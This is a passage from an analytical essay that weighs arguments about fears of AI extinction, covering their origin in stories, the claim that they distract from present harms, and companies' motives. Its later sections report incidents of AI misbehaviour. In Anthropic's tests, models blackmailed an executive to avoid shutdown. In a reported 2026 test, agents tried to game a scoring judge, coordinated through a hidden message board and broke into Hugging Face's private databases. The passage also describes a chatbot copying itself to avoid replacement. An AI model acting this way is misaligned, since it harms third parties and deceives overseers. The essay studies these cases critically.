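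Either side can easily choose cases that favour it. People who praise Wells's foresight rarely mention that he also wrote about an invasion from Mars and a man who makes himself invisible. A fair count needs a rule, fixed in advance, about which cases to include. The record is very poor if the rule includes every religious prophecy of the end of the world, but mixed if it includes only scientists' warnings about a particular physical mechanism, some of which were correct, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol.

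Successful warnings are also hard to count. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could damage the ozone layer. Governments later agreed to phase the gases out, and the worst damage never happened. Someone who looked only at the outcome might think the warning was a false alarm. Predictions of human extinction are even harder to judge by their record, because all the past ones have failed and no one would be alive to record one that came true.

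The number of cases also matters. Suppose someone finds 20 comparable warnings, all of them false. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives the next warning a 1 in 22 chance of being true, or about 4.5 per cent. With 200 false warnings, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent. A poor track record can therefore push an estimate far below 5 per cent, which the myth argument can't do. But the rule treats all the warnings as alike, and people disagree about whether a warning about AI is like a warning about a comet.

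Even an unreliable alarm may be worth acting on. An ancestor who ran from rustling leaves lost a few minutes if nothing was there, while one who ignored a predator might have died. For the same reason, a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe could justify expensive precautions, even though the catastrophe would still be unlikely.

### Hopes with the same ancestors

Hopes for AI resemble old stories and religious prophecies as closely as the fears do, so anyone who rejects the fears because of their origins should reject the hopes too. The expectation that life will go on much as before also has suspect causes, including habit, wishful thinking and, for some people, a financial interest. If a suspect cause were enough to defeat a belief, hardly anyone would be entitled to an opinion about AI. Choosing between the forecasts therefore requires comparing the evidence for each.

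Ambiguous words can also lead people to fear AI too much or expect too much of it. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, counts the fear that an armed AI with its own goals could wipe out humanity among the exaggerated dangers, and notes how many dystopian narratives now circulate. She blames much of this on terms such as "intelligence" and "autonomy", which engineers, philosophers and novelists use in different senses. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without direct human intervention, while many philosophers call a being autonomous if it makes the rules it lives by. Someone who confuses these senses may hear that an army has autonomous weapons and imagine weapons with a will of their own. Spiegel thinks such confusions feed both hopes and fears, and lead to "dystopian apathy or euphoric complacency".

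This explanation is easier to test than the one about myth, because anyone can replace the ambiguous word with a definition and see whether the argument still works. The coffee argument still works, because it requires only a machine that is autonomous in the engineer's sense. Spiegel also writes that the boundary between the two senses is fluid, and that it is hard to predict whether software will ever be autonomous in the philosopher's sense. If that is right, it is hard to be confident that the fear is exaggerated.

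### How often people argue from origins

An analysis of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose long interviews include many with AI researchers and executives, gives some idea of how much the dispute depends on the origin of the fear. The first version of the analysis, from December 2025, covered 463 episodes. The researchers used three language models for most of the work. Two of the models separately reduced what each guest said about AI to conclusions and the premises that supported them, and the third compared the results and produced a final version. The models also supplied premises that guests had left unstated, and labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

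The researchers had 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic arguments about extinction. They paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, which gave 1,118 pairs, and found a real disagreement in 1,072. The models then looked for the earliest premise on which each pair disagreed. This was a causal claim in 37 per cent of cases, a forecast in 27 per cent, and a value judgement in only about 1 per cent.

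For example, the argument extracted from Yann LeCun's interview has 12 premises, including that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, that AI will improve gradually, and that engineers made jet engines safe over decades without any single breakthrough. None of the 12 mentions fiction. In the models' comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, the basic disagreement is whether people can control advanced AI at all. LeCun thinks they can if it is designed well, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

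An enlarged version of the analysis catalogues the arguments about extinction, and only four of its 101 optimistic arguments appeal to the origin of the fear. Two guests said that a century of fiction about robot takeovers had taught people to see a takeover as a logical progression. They added that people attribute human qualities to robots and overestimate their intelligence, so the public's fear reflects culture rather than a rational assessment. Another argument was that the warnings came from status anxiety among eminent men in science, and another was that they resembled a new religion. Guests much more often denied the danger directly. Ten saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and five said that AI would lack the drives that evolution gave people.

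The worried guests also speculated about what caused their opponents' beliefs. Six blamed complacency or denial, and some of these said that researchers avoid thinking about the risks because they find them unsettling. Four guests did predict a hostile uprising in the style of Skynet or Frankenstein, so critics did not entirely invent the story they complain about. But twelve described a misaligned superintelligence that harms people while pursuing some other goal.

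These counts are rough. In the enlarged version, the proportion of disagreements that began with a value judgement rose from 1 to 11 per cent, while the proportion that began with a definition fell from 17 to 4 per cent. Such large changes suggest that the results depend heavily on which arguments the researchers included and how the models classified them. One interviewer also chose the guests, about 88 per cent of whom were men. More importantly, the method can find only the reasons that people give, or that their stated reasons seem to require. A guest whose fear came from films might never mention them, and the myth argument is about such hidden influences. The analysis shows that most of the dispute concerns causes and forecasts, but it can't show why people find them believable.

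### What stories are good for

Wells's novel helped Szilard see what would follow if an atomic bomb were possible, and so he tried to keep his patent secret. He did not treat the novel as evidence that a bomb was possible, so his use of it is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning against using fiction as evidence.

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer, mistakes it for a games company's machine and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan saw the film soon after its release and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether anything like it could happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The next year Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. He acted on what officials had found, but they investigated because of the film. The directive mainly dealt with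 people breaking into computers, which is only part of the film's plot.

Even the *Terminator* films, which risk researchers usually want to keep out of the discussion, contain an idea that those researchers share. In the second film, Skynet attacks humanity after its operators panic and try to switch it off, which resembles the coffee robot's reason for protecting its switch. Fiction has suggested remedies too. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) described a police force that stops AI systems from becoming too intelligent, long before anyone proposed a treaty to do so.

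A short imaginary scene can also make an argument easier to criticise. Vernor Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman AI safely confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, he said, such a prisoner could surely find a way to escape. Readers can see at once why confinement might fail, and also that Vinge assumes the prisoner wants to leave and the masters will not simply cut off the power.

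## Whether the warnings hide present harms or serve companies

Many critics care more about the effects of the fear of AI than about its origins. They say that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from the harms AI already causes, and that AI companies profit from such talk. The two claims need separate evidence, since either could be true without the other.

### The case that extinction talk distracts

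Before ChatGPT appeared, experts were already voicing the worry that warnings about extinction hide present harms. In the interviews behind *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, one participant said that the books of Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories that make the subject very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

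The complaint grew sharper in March 2023, when the letter calling for a six-month pause cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors objected three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They liked some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. The statement attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations" that deploy it. Part of the objection, then, is that blaming a future machine lets companies avoid responsibility for what they do with present ones.

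Swoboda and colleagues report that Gebru has also called the extinction story a diversion tactic used by some of the people who invest most heavily in AI. Melanie Mitchell makes the same complaint without accusing anyone of bad motives, telling El País that the focus on extinction "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, argues this point at length. It starts from the fact that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose. Extinction is so terrible that it tends to take priority over other concerns. The researchers compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, which says that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any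 probability above zero is still infinite, so an extremely unlikely catastrophe would outrank every ordinary harm. They say nobody really sets priorities that way. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, but societies spend relatively little on preventing an impact.

The essay also gives examples of policies on which the two aims conflict. Restrictions on publishing AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but they might also hinder efforts to make AI more transparent and to prevent monopolies. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about how their work affects existential risk, they might spend less time checking whether their models amplify social biases. These examples are the best part of the essay because readers can examine each policy's drawbacks for themselves.

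Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop, and they think most of those who raise the alarm are sincere. They object to making extinction a "global priority", the phrase used in the 2023 statement. They also write that giving priority to extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". If attention is finite, the converse must also be true, unless work on present harms also protects against future ones. They think it does, and suggest that training people to resist manipulation by today's chatbots would help against a manipulative superintelligence. Risk researchers doubt that defences built against weak systems would hold against much stronger ones.

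The essay's argument also depends on extinction by a rogue AI being "extremely unlikely". Richards and colleagues defend this claim by pointing out that AI relies on people for its electricity and chips, and that a fully automated economy is a long way off. If they are right, giving extinction a great deal of attention would be a waste. But if the chance were 10 per cent, hardly anyone would call that attention a distraction. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about what counts as a distraction.

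The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, replied to critics who dismiss the danger as too speculative. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price takes this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species, and doubts that anyone who dismisses the danger from AI can be sure the risk is that low. He answers the objection that his rule would let any far-fetched catastrophe block any project by saying that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

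Price's principle shows that people should look into the danger, but not how much a government should spend on it. Richards and colleagues already accept that some research is worthwhile. Price would prefer a single community that studies short-term and long-term risks together, partly because regulation has to deal with both.

### The hare, the tiger and the mole-rat

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, worry that headlines about extinction push other problems aside. They introduce this worry with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, and the hare decides that the Earth is ending and leads other animals in a stampede towards the sea until a lion stops them. The problems they have in mind include harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions in medicine and criminal justice, and the exclusion of people who produce little data. An average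 American household can generate a piece of digital data every six seconds while an average household in Mozambique generates none, so systems that learn from data may take no account of Mozambicans.

Jecker and colleagues also complain that people who discuss extinction by AI rarely mention nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. They assume that these are at least as likely to threaten humanity's existence, and think it inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about them. That assumption is open to question, and the neglect of these other dangers is a poor reason to neglect AI. But they sensibly compare the dangers and point out that the best policies would reduce several at once.

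Jecker and colleagues offer thin evidence that extinction has crowded out other concerns. They cite a poll in which *Nature* asked 1,600 scientists about AI in research. In it, 69 per cent feared that scientists would rely on pattern recognition without understanding, and 58 per cent feared that results would entrench bias. The poll was taken in 2023, at the height of the publicity about extinction, so these scientists at least had not lost sight of immediate harms. Jecker and colleagues end by recommending that people take existential risk seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns", a recommendation Price could accept.

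Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, offer a psychological explanation of how the crowding out might happen. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça think that threats to humanity also differ in charisma, and that Skynet has it while climate change, which the rich experience mostly as bad weather and bumpy flights, does not. They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one thing leaves less for the rest.

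To separate good reasons for worry from bad ones, they distinguish two kinds of cause. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a study showing that a fungus has begun to infect mammals. An extrinsic cause changes how much people worry without giving them any evidence, as a television series about a fungal apocalypse does. They guess that ChatGPT was an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, but that films caused part of the increase in worry.

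They expressly decline to estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves. Without such an estimate, they can show that the films increase worry but not that it is now too high. They also allow that an extrinsic influence can do good, since the film *The Day After Tomorrow* drew attention to climate change with a scenario that no climate scientist takes seriously. The *Terminator* films might conceivably have done the same for AI. They propose what they call imagination insurance, in which people from many cultures think up as many ways for humanity to end as they can, before anyone decides which ones to prepare for. If it worked, it would add rival scenarios to the ones people already consider rather than remove any.

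### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by David Thorstad and an article reporting Gebru's views:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public debate around future risks;
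   - political leaders aim their legislation at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from dealing with those harms.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues find most of its premises unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Executives are prominent in policy debates about many industries, usually because they are rich and powerful. Politicians were still dealing with current harms. Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Against the second premise, they argue that attention to one kind of risk can increase attention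 to others.

They concede that there may be some distraction. For example, cleaning racist material from training data makes sense to someone worried about bias but might do nothing to prevent a takeover. They also defend the emphasis on existential risk at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, on the grounds that international meetings naturally deal with global issues. This defence is weak, because biased or exploitative AI is a global issue too, and a summit has one agenda and lasts only a couple of days, so time spent on one subject is taken from others.

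Their reconstruction also makes the argument easier to refute than the version in Noema. Richards and colleagues don't need to show that executives dominate anything, only that institutions have limited time and money, that extinction attracts more of both than its probability warrants, and that other problems get less of both as a result. Nobody disputes the first premise. The second depends on how likely extinction is, and the third on whether attention to extinction takes time and money away from other problems.

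### What 10,800 people said

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 to test whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. The experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), had 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All were American except for half of the second group, who were British.

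Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

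The headlines about catastrophe did what one would expect. They raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of the immediate harms should have fallen. Hoes and Gilardi report these changes:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Change after headlines about catastrophe | Adjusted P value |
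|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because someone who tests many hypotheses will find some striking results by luck.

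Only the first result is clearly statistically significant, and it goes against the distraction argument, since people who had read about catastrophe thought AI was more capable of immediate harm. A critic should quote the one negative result, from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than the title of their article.

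Participants in every group also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them.

The experiments are less informative about the finite pool of worry. Researchers asked every participant directly about issues such as bias and misinformation, and so brought them to mind. Weber's idea is about everyday attention, and someone who rates a problem as serious when asked may still never think of it during an ordinary week. The results in the table also cover only AI, so they can't show whether fear of AI reduces worry about climate change, which is Agar and Vilaça's main concern. Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading such headlines for years.

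Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the findings support. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, says more cautiously that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulation. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes herself claims only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

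### Budgets, laws and news

Front pages and parliamentary hearings are limited, so editors and legislators might give bias less room even if every reader keeps worrying about it. To find out, someone would have to count stories, bills and grants on each subject before and after the spring of 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings. As some early evidence, Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money. But those organisations might have grown faster without competition from the extinction warnings.

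The campaign group AlgorithmWatch thinks concern about future AI risks does compete with attention to present harms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, note that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to research on AI safety. It also paid for a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators in charge of the US Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues grant that work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory support each other, but not when people count nearly infinite future lives, because no present harm can outweigh them.

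That doesn't apply to people who worry mainly about those now alive, and it is hard to tell whether the money came at the expense of AI ethics. A donor who believes in effective altruism might otherwise have spent the $336 million on pandemics or malaria nets, in which case AI ethics lost nothing. The sum is also about 1.3 per cent of what investors put into generative AI in 2023 alone, and some of that far larger investment in building the systems might have gone to reducing harm instead.

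Campaigners who want the public to act have a practical reason to talk about present harms anyway. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that talk of extinction has failed to produce lasting public pressure. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They are more troubled by lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If that is right, talk of extinction is a poor way to distract the general public from present harms, although it might still distract ministers and donors.

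### Fear as a sales pitch

The second claim is that the fear serves the companies. Technology writers were making it within weeks of the pause letter. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt quotes Sam Altman as saying that the worst case would be "lights out for all of us" and that people should be happy his company was a little scared. She argues that such remarks are marketing, because they imply that the product is extremely powerful, which appeals to investors and talented recruits. She borrows the idea from a critic of Facebook, who had noticed that alarm about the company's power to sway elections made it more attractive to advertisers.

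Companies can gain from extinction warnings in other ways. Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a comfortable subject for a company because it never threatens this year's profits. If AI stays under control, business continues, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile the company can fund safety research and look responsible. Frightening stories can also justify secrecy. OODA Loop repeats a journalist's 2023 observation that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were warning of extreme risks while closing their models to public scrutiny. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that if governments responded with expensive rules, large companies could afford them more easily than small ones.

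Elon Musk's part in the pause letter is perhaps the most suspicious case. His foundation provided €3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s €4 million budget in 2021, according to Weiss-Blatt. He signed the institute's call for others to stop training their most powerful models, and in July 2023 he announced an AI company of his own. A six-month pause would have helped a company that was starting late. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", as saying the letter promoted a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI". But neither Mitchell's remark nor Sparrow's footnote about wealthy funders shows that the money changed what anyone believed.

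Some people stood to gain in these examples, which is good reason to give Altman's or Musk's warnings little weight as evidence, but that doesn't establish that the fear exists because it is profitable. Most industries with a dangerous product play down the danger, as Swoboda and colleagues note of tobacco and energy companies. A company trying to avoid regulation takes a risk by telling legislators that its product could kill everyone. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company that wanted to frighten the public would have had less reason to use such agreements.

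The bill that Newsom vetoed is a good test of the claim about rivals. It concerned catastrophic risks and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the leading companies and spared almost every start-up. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, while Musk supported it. OpenAI does not seem to have been trying to turn fear into rules. A critic could answer that OpenAI wanted rules of its own design, or none at all, and liked the publicity either way. That is possible, but a critic who says so should drop the claim that the company was after regulation.

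The critics also give opposing accounts of the companies' motives. Price quotes the *Nature* editorial's claim that fear of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", while Schneier and Sanders expect the industry to welcome regulation. Different companies might have different motives, but critics would then need separate evidence for each.

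Commercial interests can explain why people dismiss the risk of extinction as easily as why they warn of it. Meta's AI leaders called the fears "ridiculous" in 2023, when their company was giving its models away and had the most to lose from restrictions on doing so. Nick Clegg, who said that current problems deserved people's full attention, was Meta's president of global affairs. A vice president at Google wrote the Noema essay with three co-authors. None of this shows that they are wrong, and people who warn of extinction should be judged by the same standard. Price advises ignoring attacks on the motives of people who raise an alarm unless the attacks bear on the credibility of what those people say.

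Some of the people who raised this alarm had little or nothing to sell. Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing died before there was an AI industry. Geoffrey Hinton left a job at Google to speak freely, and Stuart Russell teaches at a university. Weiss-Blatt thinks campaigners such as Eliezer Yudkowsky are worse than Altman, because he at least sells a product, while they sell panic. These campaigners do earn a living from the subject, but so does nearly everyone who studies a danger full time, including the people who study algorithmic bias. And a salary from a charity gives nobody a reason to help an AI company sell software.

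### The letter and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their support is hard to reconcile with the argument that the warnings serve corporate interests, because many people in such jobs own shares in their employer and would lose money if development slowed down.

Two years earlier, Price had written about another group of employees whose message was unwelcome, the engineers at the company that supplied seals for the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The night before the 1986 launch, they argued for hours that the cold might make the seals fail. NASA's officials were appalled at the idea of a delay, the company's managers gave way, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while its own engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. Price thinks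 outsiders should listen when the people who build a machine are more worried about it than the people who sell it.

The comparison has limits, as Price acknowledges. The shuttle engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the machine that AI researchers fear. A critic can add that employees who believe they are building something world-changing flatter themselves as well as their company, and that slowing the race would preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. But the letter at least shows that concern inside the companies extends beyond chief executives and their publicists.

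Soon afterwards, OpenAI itself began to accept some delays. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and OpenAI later said it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September, after further incidents in which its AI agents went beyond what they were allowed to do, it again stopped training its latest models, according to the Associated Press. Days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authority.

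Someone who takes the warnings seriously can say that a company using fear only as marketing would issue warnings without giving up training time and a finished product. A critic can reply that OpenAI had little choice once its agents had attacked another company's systems, since lawsuits and new laws would have hurt it more than a delay. The critic can also point to 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 as potentially dangerous, benefited from the publicity, and released the model nine months later.

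Both readings may be partly right, since a company can be frightened and also protect itself. The pauses are better evidence than the speeches because they followed specific faults in particular systems, and outsiders can ask to see the test results and check whether OpenAI fixed the faults before resuming.

They also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers does damage today, and its makers can be held responsible for that damage, as Gebru and her co-authors demand. The break-in is also a small-scale example of what people who fear a loss of control have been warning about.

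## What AI systems have done, and whether the stories shaped it

The myth argument works only if people have no good reason to fear AI apart from the stories they grew up with. For a long time, risk researchers had little evidence besides thought experiments and small laboratory failures, such as the agent that ran to the coin's old spot. Since 2025 they have been able to cite AI systems that blackmailed people in tests and, in July 2026, agents that broke into a real company. Critics dispute what these events mean. There is also some evidence that the old stories helped cause the behaviour, which would complicate the argument for both sides.

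### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it called "agentic misalignment". *When AI Agents Turn Rogue* (Wolf, 2025) reports that Anthropic gave 16 leading models access to the email of simulated companies and let them send messages without asking anyone. In one scenario Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, had the job of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair.

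PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* reports that the models had harmless business goals. When the company threatened a model's existence or changed direction in a way that conflicted with its goal, models from several developers resorted to blackmail, at rates of up to 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*).

That figure is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. Anthropic wrote the scene to provoke bad behaviour, and put the threat and the compromising secret in the same inbox. But nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. Anthropic drew the modest conclusion that companies should be cautious about giving such models sensitive information with little supervision.

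### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, agents did serious harm outside a simulation. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. Over six days they studied about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done and written, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

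OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. The test designers estimated that, by accident, 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board.

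Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded from it that a judge would check their records and fail any agent that had not obtained its code in the intended way. So hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the judge. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about the scoring. About 700 agents took part and reached private databases before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

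As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a judge. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents wrote around the time they joined the attack. Ninety-seven agents showed an interest in the scoring system, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in gaining credentials or infrastructure that might be useful. About 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand the scoring, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted to find solutions.

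The agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be manipulation. Three to six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

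### Rebels, optimisers and volunteers

METR found that the agents were mainly concerned with how their work would be marked. They put great effort into fooling the scorer and often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but they wrote about evading people only rarely and weakly. The clearest examples of evading people were the misleading labels they attached to harmful files. METR found no sign of the motive Karel Čapek gives his robots, who rise up because they think themselves better than their masters.

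This is much closer to the indifferent optimiser that Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell described in 2016. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could exploit a particular weakness, but the agents pursued a passing score, and they turned to Hugging Face only because it seemed a likely source of help. Norbert Wiener had warned about machines that pursue goals this literally. The agents' focus on credentials and infrastructure also fits instrumental convergence, since such access is useful for almost any task.

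The optimiser picture doesn't fit all of the agents' behaviour. Many gave up some of their own chance of passing to help the others, and some ran experiments that were likely to wreck their own task. In one exchange, an agent told another to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for a death that a player can't undo, and the second agent ran the experiment. Neither a robot that cared only about fetching its own coffee nor a machine with a survival instinct would do this. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour, but METR did not investigate how it arose.

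The agents also showed some regard for rules. They could say what was wrong with the attack, and one obeyed a veto on sending the email. David Thorstad argues that a system becomes dangerous only if it cares far too little about the things that should restrain it. The agents' regard for rules was enough to stop the email but did not keep them off another company's servers.

METR acknowledges considerable uncertainty about all this. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model to which METR had no access. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified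 as an experiment. The reasons a model writes down before acting also may not be what caused it to act.

OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, though it supplied about $400,000 in computing credits and could remove confidential material from the report. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she personally considered the incident "a major warning shot".

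### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Sceptics had questioned evidence of this kind before the break-in. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird", some observers thought she had invented a name for it. She could equally have been pointing out the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace had raised a chimpanzee named Nim, hoping to show that apes could form sentences. When he later studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts.

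Summerfield and colleagues saw three of the same faults in the study of scheming: researchers attribute human traits to AI systems too readily, rely too heavily on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are looking for. They call for better experiments and don't claim that AI systems can't scheme.

*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, shows how such anecdotes spread. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said on television that GPT-4, unable to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots off websites, hired a person to do it and pretended to have poor eyesight. According to the transcripts, researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and prompted it when it lost track. The model did make up the excuse about its eyesight, which the essay attributes to the many online accounts of people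 with impaired vision struggling with these puzzles.

Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience in 2025 about a chatbot that learned it was going to be replaced and copied itself to another server. He took this as a sign that it didn't want to be shut down. But the researchers had instructed it to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and had shown it a company email that explained how it might copy itself.

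When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he gave the argument from instrumental convergence, that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it has to survive to do what people ask of it. Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave this way. Someone sent to fetch coffee, for example, doesn't start by gathering all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that nothing can care about surviving unless its existence is precarious, as a living body's is, and that a chatbot's words have no effect on whether it continues to exist. If a machine did care, he expects it would put its own existence before its owner's errands and often refuse to work.

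The events of July weaken some of these objections. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face or to succeed at any cost, and their instructions explicitly limited them to one method. The incident also involved 700 agents, so it is more than an anecdote about a single conversation. Mitchell's point about coffee is harder to defend as a general reassurance, because these systems did begin collecting access and tools far beyond what their task required, though nowhere near all the world's resources.

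The evidence gives more support to other parts of the sceptics' case. Agents that volunteer to end their own runs are no evidence of a will to live, and Di Paolo may well be right that current systems have none. But the break-in shows that a system can do damage without one. Mitchell had acknowledged this risk, telling Quanta that a model with access to someone's bank account could cause a catastrophe "even if they're just role-playing". Summerfield's warning about attributing human traits to AI applies directly to METR's report, which refers to altruism and sacrifice among "peers" and relies on an AI reader whose interpretations tended to favour the agents. Readers can doubt that description and still accept that the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, since the company found them there.

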